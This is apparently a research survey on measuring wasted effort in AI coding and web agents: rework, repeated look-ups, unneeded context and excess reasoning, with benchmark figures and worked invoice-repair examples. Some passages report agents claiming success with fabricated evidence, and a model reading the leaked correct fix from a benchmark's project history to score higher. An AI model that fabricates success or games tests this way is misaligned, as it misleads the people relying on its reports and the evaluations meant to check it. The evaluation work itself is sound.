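In the invoice run, the edit at step 6 was faulty and the test at step 7 exposed it. The agent would have tested a correct edit too, so step 7 isn't rework. The second edit and the second test are rework, and they make up two of the ten steps, or 20 per cent. The share of tokens is higher, at 29 per cent, because repairs tend to come late, when the context is longest. If the first edit had been right, the model would have read about 71,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

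First-pass yield, a term from manufacturing, is the share of units that get through a process without repair or scrap. For an agent, the unit can be a step or a whole run. If each of $n$ steps succeeds first time with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the yield for whole runs is

$$Y=p^{\,n},\qquad\text{for example}\quad 0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right first time completes about 60 per cent of ten-step runs without a failed step, and about 13 per cent of forty-step runs. To complete 90 per cent of forty-step runs without a failure, it would need to get about 99.7 per cent of its steps right first time.

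The same agent can have a small rework share. If it retries each failed step until the step succeeds, ten steps take about 10.5 attempts on average, and only 5 per cent of the effort is rework. Yield therefore measures how often something goes wrong, while the rework share measures the effort spent fixing it. Real errors aren't independent, because one misread request can spoil several steps in the same run. More runs are therefore free of errors than the formula predicts.

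*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring yield. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run. Of the 610 runs that succeeded (34 per cent), only 29 per cent had no observable error, so roughly one run in ten was both successful and clean. The figure is a poor guide to today's yield because the models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones. It does show how far yield can fall below the success rate.

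### Counting retries and repairs

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, applied language-model classifiers to about 43,000 trajectories from engineers' everyday use of a coding agent. In 14.0 per cent of trajectories there were tool-call failures that the agent did not correct, and in 5.2 per cent there were loops. Signs of a loop included three or more similar calls in a row and repeated edits to one file. These percentages count affected trajectories rather than wasted steps, and they may exclude cases in which the agent retried once and succeeded.

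*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) counted wasted steps in coding runs by comparing them with a reference merged from several successful runs of the same task. It looked for "blind retries", in which the agent repeats similar actions instead of working out why they failed. Successful runs wasted 11.4 steps per instance in the group with the lowest quality scores and 2.7 in the group with the highest. Blind retries lower the quality score, which may explain some of that gap. The method also ignores any behaviour that appears in the reference, so a retry that the reference runs needed too doesn't count as waste.

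Failed runs contain a lot of repair work that achieves nothing. Zhao and colleagues marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered, then recorded what it mostly did with its remaining steps.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all remaining steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
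| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Stopped almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took twelve. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a recovery, but the comparison only weakly supports this. A failed recovery ends only when the agent gives up or runs out of steps, so it would tend to be longer even if the twelfth step were as likely to work as the second.

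A low rework share isn't necessarily a good sign either, because an agent that ignores its errors does no rework. Error messages and other signals of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 per cent). But in 92 per cent of the successful runs, the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37 per cent of the failed runs.

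### Counting edits that the agent undoes

A trajectory records tool calls but not the state of the files between them, so anyone counting reversals has to replay the edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a replay that reproduced the submitted code exactly for 96.7 per cent of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes each block of changed lines to the last step that edited it. This works for studying the finished code, but counting rework also requires the earlier versions. In the invoice run, if both edits changed the same block, this method would attribute the block to step 8 and omit the faulty edit at step 6.

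Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, compare every intermediate state with known correct fixes. Let $D(t)$ be the share of the nearest correct fix that is still missing at time $t$, and let $M(t)$ be the lowest value $D$ has reached so far. Backtracking is the difference:

$$B(t)=D(t)-M(t).$$

Suppose an agent has written three quarters of a fix and then deletes a third of what it wrote. The missing share rises from a quarter, its lowest value so far, to a half, so $B$ is 0.25. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks, but average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Opus. Both values are small, but success rates alone would not show the difference.

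Backtracking rises only when an agent loses correct text, so it does not capture all rework. Suppose the invoice fix changes two lines and the agent gets one right at step 6. Then $D$ falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 0 when the agent corrects the other line at step 8. Backtracking stays at zero throughout, even though step 8 is rework. Adding twenty useless lines and then deleting them would not affect the measure either.

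Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, count such additions directly. If $N_0$ is the set of classes, methods and similar elements in the original code, and $N_t^-$ is the set of elements that disappear at turn $t$, the number of additions that the agent later removes is

$$S_4=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|N_t^-\setminus N_0\right|.$$

The researchers also counted deleted elements that came back, and measured the share of each turn's changes made to elements the agent had already changed. The agents received 60 Java programs that were already clean, and a simulated user asked them ten times to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. On the 50 shorter programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13.0 of its own additions per program, and GPT-5.5 removed 1.5. Between 23 and 26 per cent of the GPT models' changes were to elements they had already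 changed, compared with 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

The counts are less clear evidence of rework. The formula identifies a method by its name and signature, so if an agent renames a method it wrote earlier, the old name counts as a removal. More importantly, the removed code may have worked. The agent added something nobody needed, which is overproduction, and then removed it while the user kept asking for more changes.

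### Planned iteration and failed experiments

Some programmers write a test before the code it checks, run it to confirm that it fails, and then write the code. If the invoice agent had begun with a test for correct discounted totals, that test would have failed on the old code. The edit that followed would not have been rework, because none of the agent's earlier work was defective. A program that counted failed tests would wrongly record rework here. So would someone who applied Zeng and colleagues' action labels literally, because running a test is labeled "verify" and responding to a failed test is labeled "recover".

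Reverted edits raise the same difficulty. Suppose invoices are a cent out and the agent suspects the tax calculation. It switches the calculation off, sees that the invoices are still a cent out, and switches it back on. The edit it undid was an experiment that ruled out a cause. Gupta and colleagues describe a real case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately reverted a change, which exposed a second bug, and then solved the task. An experiment that turns out to have been unnecessary is a detour rather than rework.

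An edit is harder to classify when the agent meant it as a repair but its failure revealed the real cause of the problem. It should count as rework, because almost any failure reveals something, and excluding those that do would leave the category nearly empty. The most workable rule is to classify a step by what the agent was trying to do before it saw the result. The agent's reasoning often states this, but some providers don't release that reasoning, and then the person labelling the step has to guess.

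An agent developing a machine-learning model may try dozens of versions, and one that scores worse than the last isn't meaningfully defective. *TraceML* (2026) therefore separates regaining a lost score from returning to an earlier approach. Codex regained its previous best score after 89 per cent of its setbacks, yet agents almost never returned to an earlier approach. Counting reversals would make these agents look efficient, but it wouldn't show whether they should have abandoned a poor approach sooner.

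### Who caused the rework

Rework in an agent's trajectory can come from the harness as well as the model. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at the same reasoning effort in several harnesses, on the same tasks from SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of visible actions that went to recovering from problems differed by about 20 percentage points between harnesses.

They then read the harnesses' code to find out why. OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw all started the software tasks in the wrong Python environment. When the agent tried to run the project, the program could not find the libraries it needed, and in many trajectories the agent retried repeatedly. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own runtime then rejected, so the call failed regardless of the model's judgement and the agent had to make it again.

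Kimi-K3 did show one habit at nearly the same rate in every harness. On SWE-bench Verified, it often wrote out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix and later abandoned it. It hardly ever did this on MCP-Atlas, so the habit seems to depend on the combination of model and task. Running the same model in different harnesses is a good way to separate these causes, but it doesn't measure how many steps the agent wasted because the environment was wrong. Measuring that would require correcting the environment and rerunning the same tasks.

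*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast in the search for security flaws. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent built on OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58, while an agent called Cybench succeeded on five for $49.34. Lu and colleagues suggest that Cybench cuts off old history and so forces the model to repeat its analysis. That is plausible, but the two agents also differ in other ways, and each task ran only once.

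Tools can also cause failures, and the number of retries can then be misleading. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five GPT models on 24 situations in which a service temporarily refused a request because it had received too many requests. When the error message read "Wait before retrying.", the agents recovered in only 6 per cent of trials on average. When it specified a wait of a few seconds and the call to repeat, they recovered in 88 per cent. Tool calls per trial rose from 0.37 to 1.42 and tokens from 3,098 to 5,409. The better message produced more retries because the agents had been giving up with the other one, so a metric that penalised every retry would give the worse message a better score.

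Users sometimes change a request while the agent is working. *Revisable by Design* (2026) compares ways of handling such changes. Starting again from the beginning wasted 11.41 steps per run, or 38 per cent of the total, while a method that kept whatever still applied wasted 0.78, or 3 per cent. But the second method also took more productive steps, 26.8 compared with 18.8, so the total fell only from about 30 steps to 28. The wasted share should therefore be reported with the total. The discarded work wasn't defective when the agent did it, so it belongs in a separate count of work lost to changed requests.

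### When every retry looks reasonable

Zeng and colleagues also removed the agents' internet access on SWE-bench Verified. The agents often kept trying to install software they could no longer download, or looked for other ways to get the same resources. The runs produced substantially more output, but the measured waste share fell.

This happened because the judge assessed the retries one at a time. Trying another source after a failed download is sensible, so the judge mostly left such attempts unmarked. The unmarked retries added to the total tokens but not to the tokens counted as waste. For example, if 18,000 of 100,000 output tokens are marked as waste, the share is 18 per cent. If the agent spends another 50,000 tokens on hopeless retries that each look reasonable, and none are marked, the share drops to 12 per cent.

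Rework counts can avoid this problem by grouping attempts according to what the agent is trying to achieve. Five different commands to install the same library then count as one attempt and four retries, even if each command was sensible. If they failed because there was no network, the count should still record that as the cause, since the agent's commands may have been correct.

A harness can also use such a count while the agent is running. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that recognises six types of error and adds specific recovery advice. After three failed recoveries from the same error, it stops prompting and lets the agent move on or ask the user for help. The limit of three is a rule of thumb, and such a limit only works if the harness can detect when two different-looking failures have the same cause.

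### Rework that a person does later

Suppose the invoice agent had skipped its tests after the first edit and told the owner that the job was done. The trajectory would have seven steps and a rework share of zero, and from the record it would look like a clean first pass. The careful ten-step run has a rework share of 20 per cent. The metric wrongly ranks the careful run as worse because it doesn't count the work the owner would have to do to repair the second fault.

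Measuring both kinds of repair in the same unit changes the ranking. Suppose the ten-step run costs 50 cents, including 10 cents of rework. The short run costs 35 cents, but the owner later spends $25 worth of time finding and correcting the fault. Including that time, rework makes up about 99 per cent of the short run's cost.

An agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal escaped errors, meaning mistakes still present when the agent declares the task finished. Zhao and colleagues found that 26 per cent of failed runs contained fabricated evidence of success. Independent tests catch many escaped errors but miss others. Of the 122 successful runs with the lowest quality scores in Sahoo and colleagues' data, 41 were incomplete repairs that passed because the tests did not cover the missing part.

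A company can record some of the human work as it happens. Nanda and colleagues tracked how often engineers had to step in during a session, and a system that detected trouble and advised the agent reduced that number in a live trial. Repairs that people make weeks later are harder to trace. A company could track who next changes the lines an agent wrote, but it would have to separate corrections from edits made because the software's requirements changed.

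Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, set out the cost in a theoretical model. If a person spends time $r$ reviewing an AI system's work, an error escapes with probability $p(r)$, and an escaped error takes an average of $\mu_R$ to correct, the expected human time per task is

$$\tau_A=r+p(r)\,\mu_R.$$

A person might take 30 minutes to do a task alone. If reviewing an agent's work takes 10 minutes, and one task in ten has an error that escapes review and takes three hours to correct, the average is 28 minutes of human time per task, two fewer than working alone. If more than one task in nine has such an error, using the agent takes people more time than it saves. Just above that rate, almost nine tasks in ten would still need only the 10-minute review, so someone who checked only a few finished tasks could easily miss the ones that needed hours of correction.

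## Motion: repeated look-ups, searches and dead ends

Motion is wasted effort in which an agent moves through files, pages and tools without finding new relevant information, even if it makes no mistake that anyone has to repair. For example, it may look up the same refund policy twice, or guess at an address the customer has already given.

A second copy of a relevant file adds no new information, whereas the customer-address file in the invoice run was new but irrelevant. Repetition is easier to detect than irrelevance because a program can find most repeats without information about what the task needed.

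### A rule for repeated look-ups

A step is a repeated look-up if the agent has already called the same tool with the same arguments, and nothing has happened since that could have changed the answer. Let $u_j$ be the tool called at step $j$, $x_j$ its arguments, and $E_{ij}$ the set of events between steps $i$ and $j$ that could have changed the answer. Step $j$ is a repeat if, for some earlier step $i$,

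$$u_i=u_j,\qquad x_i=x_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{ij}=\varnothing .$$

A repeated check is not wasted if its answer could have changed, even if it didn't. An agent that reruns a test after an edit and sees the same failure has learned that the edit didn't help.

**Re-reading an edited file.** *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) stores tool results for reuse during training. If an agent prints a file, patches it and prints it again, a store that checks only the tool and its arguments returns the old text. *TVCACHE* therefore reuses a result only when every earlier call that could have altered the environment was also the same. A count of waste can use a looser rule. Editing the address file doesn't alter the invoice file, so reading the invoice file again afterwards is still a repeat. For a file read, $E_{ij}$ needs to include only changes to that file, while for a test it includes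 changes to any code the test runs.

The rule accepts some needless reading. Editing tools often return the changed passage, so an agent that reopens the file straight afterwards may see nothing new. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task on which every earlier failed run edited the code and then kept reading without running the tests. The rule would accept re-reading the edited file there, although the agent would probably have learned more from running a test.

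**Polling a live page.** Suppose an agent publishes a new version of the web shop and reloads a status page every five seconds for the ten minutes this takes. The page can change between reloads even though the agent changes nothing. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks and a sensor reading for seconds. Elapsed time therefore belongs in $E_{ij}$ once it is long enough for the answer to change. With elapsed time included, the 120 reloads don't count as repeats, but they may still be too frequent. Reloading once a minute would take ten calls and delay the agent by about half a minute on average. With 14,000 tokens of context, the other 110 calls make the model read about 1.5 million tokens.

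**Re-reading a file whose text has left the context.** Many harnesses summarise or cut old text when the context fills up. If the agent then reopens an unchanged file, the rule flags a repeat. The agent did process the same text twice, but it needed the text and no longer had it. Such repeats should be counted separately and attributed to the harness, provided there is evidence that the text had gone. Lu and Chen accept a case only if the record shows the text before its removal, the context afterwards and the agent fetching the text again. They found two cases in 160 runs that used some cost-saving method.

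Exact matching also misses small variations, such as a search for "discount invoice rounding error" followed by one for "discount invoice rounding error fix". *CARE-PO* uses a looser check. It counts two calls as near-duplicates if they use the same tool, their arguments overlap by at least 80 per cent and their results overlap by at least 90 per cent. Overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both calls, measured separately for arguments and results. The arguments of the two searches just meet the 80 per cent threshold. The check would also flag a sensible reload of a page that had not changed, because the results would match. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses an LLM judge to separate wasteful repetition from useful repetition, with heavy penalties for identical steps that add nothing and slight ones for similar attempts that bring progress.

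### Five files and one bug

Suppose the rounding fault is equally likely to be in any of five files, and the agent finds it in the fifth. In hindsight, opening the first four looks wasted. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) measures efficiency as necessary evidence divided by all the evidence collected, which gives 0.2 if each file is one piece of evidence. The judge in *ET-Agent* (2026) would probably flag the first four openings too, because its instructions define a tool call as redundant if its result does not contribute to the final answer.

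But the agent learned something from each wrong file. The chance that the next file was the right one rose from 1/5 to 1/4, then to 1/3, to 1/2 and finally to certainty. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. The four "wasted" openings supplied

$$\log_2\tfrac54+\log_2\tfrac43+\log_2\tfrac32+\log_2 2=\log_2 5\approx 2.32\text{ bits},$$

which is all the information there was about the fault's location. The agent knew where the fault was before it opened the fifth file, and needed that file only to read and repair the code. By the definition of motion, none of the four openings qualifies, since each ruled out a real candidate.

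A hindsight score also depends heavily on luck. The same agent would have scored 1 if the fault had been in the first file and 0.5 if it had been in the second.

Exploration becomes avoidable when the agent had reason to look somewhere else first. Suppose an error message makes one file 60 per cent likely to hold the fault and leaves 10 per cent for each of the others. Opening the likely file first takes 2.0 openings on average, and leaving it until last takes 4.0. If $p_k$ is the probability that the $k$-th file opened holds the fault, the avoidable exploration is

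$$\sum_k k\,p_k-\min_{\text{orders}}\sum_k k\,p_k ,$$

or two openings for the agent that leaves the likely file until last. This measure treats a poor order the same whether or not the agent gets lucky. Like any foresight standard, it depends on an estimate of what the agent knew.

Some wasted effort is clear without an estimate. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, describes two runs that succeeded despite unnecessary steps. In one, a user wanted to go to a McDonald's and had supplied the destination, but the agent made five searches based on wrong guesses before using it. In the other, the user twice told the agent to handle the booking itself, and the agent asked about the same address three more times.

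Whether a look-up is avoidable also depends on the agent's tools. A single search across all five files might have found the rounding code, but an agent without a search tool has to open the files.

### How the baseline changes the count

Suppose the five-file run took nine steps: a search, five file openings, an edit, a test and a closing message. The number of surplus steps depends on whose path the run is compared with.

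| Baseline | Steps in the baseline | Surplus steps in the run |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who already knows the faulty file | 4 | 5 |
| The best known run, which opened the right file first | 5 | 4 |
| A person new to the code, who opens three files | 7 | 2 |

The expert's path includes no search, so comparing the agent with the expert measures the value of knowing the code as much as the agent's inefficiency. The newcomer is the fairest comparison here, because someone searching five equally likely files would open three on average to find the right one.

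Comparing a run with the best known run needs no human labour, but the best known run gets shorter as researchers collect more runs. If each run opens the files in a random order, the chance that at least one starts with the right file is 67 per cent for five runs and 99 per cent for twenty. An old run's count of surplus steps can therefore rise as new runs are added. Real runs vary less. Li and colleagues compared failed attempts at the same programming task and found that the sets of files they edited overlapped by 84 per cent on average. If every known run starts down the same dead end, comparing them with the best one won't count that dead end as wasted effort.

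Most studies of agents that operate a computer through its screen compare them with people, and the result depends on what counts as a step. Abhyankar and colleagues first counted each human action as a step, then grouped actions that a person could carry out from the same view of the screen into single steps. Grouping shortened the average human route through a spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5. The best agent's efficiency score fell from 15.6 to 9.6 per cent, although its runs had not changed. The two ways of counting account for the range of 2.7 to 4.3 in their headline result. The agents they tested are also out of date, with a best success rate about half the 83.5 per cent that *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

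In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of office software tasks, Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 2.1 times as many on complex ones. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for the simple tasks and 41.4 for the complex ones, so the agent's extra steps per task rose from about 13 to about 46 even though the ratio fell.

*ComponentBench* checked how much the choice of person matters. Its reference is the shorter of two attempts by one person. Two other people differed from it by a factor of only 1.05, compared with 1.27 to 3.02 for the agents. The tasks average only 2.7 steps, though, and people probably differ more when they have to search. Scores also depend on how many extra steps are allowed. Allowing twice the human number of steps raises Gemini 3 Flash's score from 56.1 to 85.3 per cent.

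Equal counts can also hide different behaviour. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) notes that agents often type a long web address or command where people click through the interface. An agent that avoids five clicks this way and then makes five pointless ones has the same total as a person who did neither.

### Removable calls in web research

CARE-PO used an LLM judge instead of a reference path to assess each tool call. The 221 trajectories came from two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on GAIA, a set of questions that usually take several look-ups to answer. The judge marked a call as removable if the agent could have left it out, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

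The judge found at least one removable call in 183 trajectories, or 82.8 per cent. Those trajectories contained 5.7 removable calls on average, and 68.0 per cent of all calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80.2 per cent of its trajectories compared with 85.7 per cent.

These figures imply only about two necessary calls per question, which is surprisingly few for GAIA. The definition may explain part of this. When an agent ends with a wrong answer, there may be no sound chain of evidence that depends on its calls, so the judge can mark almost any of them as removable. Because calls can be merged, three narrow searches also count as removable if one better search would have replaced them, though the agent may not have known that when it started.

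The researchers sorted the waste into three forms. A trajectory can contain more than one.

| Form | Typical behaviour | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing | Irrelevant searches, further checks of a settled fact, one look-up split into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | The same request again, with the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
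| Missed evidence | A useful clue appears, and the agent searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

Removable calls, which added nothing, were the most common form of wasted motion, and trajectories containing them had the lowest error rate. This is partly because a form that appears in nine out of ten trajectories cannot have an error rate far from the average. The counts imply an average error rate of between 43 and 48 per cent across all 183 trajectories, so those with removable calls were about as accurate as the rest. Repeated calls are a much stronger warning sign of error. The same counts imply that trajectories with removable calls but no repeated ones were wrong at most 12 per cent of the time.

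The repetition may not have caused the errors, because an agent stuck on a hard question is likely both to repeat itself and to fail. *ComponentBench* supports this explanation. Of its failed runs, 55.8 per cent ended in a loop of repeated actions, and loops were common whatever had originally gone wrong. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that had to make Bing the default search engine. Its planning model correctly chose to click the list of search engines, but a second model kept giving the wrong screen position. Loops took up 72 of the 100 steps, and one loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes. Stopping the loops would have saved money, but the agent still would not have completed the task.

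When an agent misses evidence, the remedy can be an additional call. In one trajectory, only five of the twenty calls advanced the task. The results of six calls included a link to the table the agent needed, but the agent never opened it. One more call to open that link at the right moment could have made many of the others unnecessary.

The first form also includes what *CARE-PO* calls "over-verification", which means continuing to confirm a fact after the agent has enough information to finish. In one example, the untrained 27B model needed a number from a clinical trial record. It found the trial with its first search and fetched the page with its second call, but made 15 calls in all, seven of them repeated searches for the same trial. Two versions trained to make fewer calls used three and seven. The version that made seven used the four additional calls for checking, with two searches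 to confirm the trial's identifier and two short programs to confirm the figure. All three answers were correct, so the additional checks look wasteful in hindsight, but if the first page had been the wrong one, they might have been the only way to find out. A judge that reads a finished trajectory and knows the correct answer will therefore have difficulty assessing how useful such checks were.

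To test the judge, the researchers compared its labels with the results of the near-duplicate check on 7,964 calls. The check flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge labelled 99.8 per cent of those removable. This is good evidence that the judge recognises obvious repeats, but it doesn't show how well the judge identifies irrelevant searches or surplus checks, where mistakes are more likely.

### Text the agent no longer needs

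Once the agent has found the bug, the four other files are of little further use. Opening them was reasonable, but their text stays in the context and counts as inventory. At 3,000 tokens per file, the model reads another 120,000 tokens over the next ten steps.

Xiao and colleagues examined 100 trajectories of a coding agent and found such text in almost all of them. They distinguish three kinds:

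- Useless information was never relevant, such as cache files in a directory listing, or the names of hundreds of tests that passed.
- Redundant information appears more than once. To edit a file, the agent quotes the old passage, which it has already read, and writes the new one, which the tool then repeats in its reply.
- Expired information was relevant to an earlier step. Their example is an agent that opens each file in a list of search results until it finds the faulty one.

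AgentDiet, a trimming method, replaces such text with a short note. In one step of 1,995 tokens, 1,714 were mostly lines reporting passed tests. The shortened version had 259 tokens and still reported the one failed test. The researchers first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old text, but it often continued the repair without using it, even when they explicitly told it to.

Removing too much inventory creates motion, because the agent has to fetch the deleted text again. On 100 tasks, the unmodified agent solved 65 and took an average of 39.7 steps. With AgentDiet's selective trimming, it also solved 65 and took 38.9 steps. When the researchers deleted every long step outright after a short delay, it solved 58 and took 45.4 steps. But outright deletion was cheaper, at 66 per cent of the original cost against 78 per cent for selective trimming. Ranking methods by step count can therefore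 give the opposite order to ranking them by cost.

Lu and Chen later tried AgentDiet with four agents that look for security flaws in software, on ten tasks each.

| Agent | Cost without AgentDiet | Cost with AgentDiet | Tasks solved, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | $21.43 | $15.94 | 8 / 8 |
| OpenCode | $8.58 | $11.26 | 10 / 10 |
| Cybench | $49.34 | $28.10 | 5 / 4 |
| EnIGMA | $21.06 | $25.24 | 5 / 4 |

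Even Codex's saving is doubtful, because trimming raised the cost by 10 per cent on the seven tasks it solved both with and without trimming. Each task ran only once per setting, and costs vary so much between identical runs that chance could explain several of these differences. Still, the results suggest that the savings on ordinary software repairs may not apply to other agents and longer investigations.

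### Where the tokens go in a long search

These runs are part of a larger set of 200 in which Lu and Chen tracked what the agents used their tokens for. The 200 runs used 777 million tokens, 43.1 per cent of them for finding and understanding code and 17.3 per cent for reasoning about possible flaws. The combined share ranged from 44 per cent in Codex to 71 per cent in EnIGMA.

The labels describe the purpose of a step, so the same search command can belong to different categories. In an early version of the labels, finding and understanding code accounted for 55.8 per cent. The researchers moved about 3,000 steps, most of them to the category for reasoning, because the agent had been reading code to test a specific suspicion. People who labelled a random sample of steps without seeing the final labels chose the same label for 94 per cent of them.

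Lu and Chen warn that the 43.1 per cent does not measure redundant reading, because it includes the history that the model re-reads at every step, and because an agent can't find a flaw in code it hasn't read. In 38 of the runs there was no sign that the agent ever tested a possible solution, and all 38 failed. But agents in other runs kept reading after their first test, often to refine an idea, so reading late in a run is not necessarily motion.

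An experiment with better tools indicates more directly how much of this effort was avoidable. It used an interface that returns related pieces of code together and saves what the agent has already worked out, so that the agent has less to look up again. On 20 tasks, total cost fell by 18.0 per cent for Codex and 23.7 per cent for OpenCode, and neither agent's success rate fell. The interface also analyses the code for the agent, so only part of that saving comes from fewer look-ups.

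## Overprocessing: more reasoning and text than the task needs

Overprocessing is work beyond what the result requires. For example, an agent can open the right file at the first attempt but reason about it for far longer than the repair needs. Overprocessing includes reasoning that changes neither the answer nor the next action, repeating the plan before each step, and making improvements nobody requested. In the invoice repair, rewriting the rounding function to handle forty currencies is overprocessing because the shop sells in only one. Adding a separate currency converter would be overproduction.

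### Use, removable text and marginal return

Three quantities can suggest that an agent reasons too much, and they often disagree. Usage is the number of tokens the agent produces. The removable share is the part that could go without losing useful work. The marginal return is the success that the last increment of effort adds. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the success rates at a lower and a higher effort setting, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the tokens used, then

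$$\text{marginal return}=\frac{S_2-S_1}{U_2-U_1}.$$

Usage and the removable share describe a single run as it happened, but measuring the marginal return requires comparing runs at different settings.

Zeng and colleagues measured all three with Kimi-K3, whose reasoning-effort setting controls how much it reasons before it acts. They ran the model at four effort levels on the same tasks from four benchmarks.

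| Change in effort | Change in tokens | Success rate | Share of added tokens on tasks with the same outcome | Share on failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to Low | −1.48 million | Slightly higher | – | – |
| Low to High | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| High to Max | +0.80 million | No measurable gain | 81% | 12% |

When reasoning effort rose from Low to High, a million additional tokens raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points. From High to Max, additional tokens produced no measurable improvement. Turning reasoning off did not save tokens, because on software repairs and retail customer service, Kimi-K3 then wrote about twelve times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls as it did at Low.

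The 81 per cent is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because the equivalent figure from Low to High was 69 per cent and that increase was clearly worthwhile. A setting that applies to every task will spend most of its additional tokens on tasks that would have succeeded or failed anyway. The drop from 27 to 12 per cent in the last column is more informative. The remaining 7 per cent of the tokens added at Max presumably went to tasks that High solved and Max did not, which would help explain why the overall rate stayed level.

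### Effort that stops paying without becoming removable

At Max, Kimi-K3 produced 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per run as at Low. The final step up to Max did not raise the success rate, yet the judge rated an average of 66 per cent of the reasoning at Max as not wasteful. On the tasks that both High and Max solved, Max cost 1.62 times as much as High, but the waste share rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 per cent.

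Suppose such a task costs $1.00 at High and $1.62 at Max. Based on these averages, 24 cents of the cost at High and 40 cents of the cost at Max are waste. About 45 of the extra 62 cents therefore paid for work that the judge would keep, on a task that was already solved at High.

This is possible because the judge assesses whether a passage is useful within its own run, while the marginal return depends on whether a different, shorter run would have done as well. At Low, the invoice agent might notice that the code rounds before it applies the discount, and correct that line. At Max, it might also work out what happens with refunds, two discounts at once and free items, find that the same correction handles them all, and then make it. Each conclusion is new, so none can be cut as repetition, but the owner receives the same repair. The additional reasoning would have mattered if refunds had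 behaved differently, but they didn't, so its marginal return was zero.

Kimi-K3's use of the additional effort fits this explanation. On software repairs, it took more steps, and checking grew the most as a share of its reasoning. On customer-service tasks, it took about the same number of steps but reasoned more within each, especially about looking things up. On every set of tasks, the share of reasoning that only drew conclusions from information already available fell or barely changed.

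Higher effort also changed the removable text in the reasoning, which generally had fewer detours and more restating. On most benchmarks, the wasteful share was highest early in a run, so a limit that cuts reasoning off at the end would mostly remove less wasteful text.

The 66 per cent may be too high. The same judge accepted hopeless retries when each looked sensible by itself, and it could likewise accept an unnecessary consideration that looked sensible. The result also comes from a single model.

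### How far to trust a measured return

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting of eight models, including Kimi-K3. They also found that cost generally rose with effort on tasks that a model solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at very high effort, and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The highest ratio in any of their comparisons was 42. They conclude that effort acts as a fixed multiplier rather than a budget that a model uses only when a task is hard.

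A user who pays for high reasoning effort and gets a correct fix cannot tell whether low effort would have been enough. Sun and colleagues therefore call reasoning effort a credence good. Economists use this term for a product or service, such as some car repairs, when buyers cannot tell whether they needed it even after using it.

Rerunning the task at other settings can answer the question, but several things distort the comparison, starting with chance. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at very high effort. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Each task ran only once per setting, and when the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The lower score is weak evidence that more effort hurt performance.

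Higher effort can also help an agent look up the answer instead of working it out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent, so part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning had come from looking up the solution.

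Easy tasks can hide any benefit of more effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one of them. The model already had full marks at its default setting, so more effort could not have improved its scores. The experiment measures the cost of more effort on these tasks, but gives very little evidence about whether it would help on harder ones.

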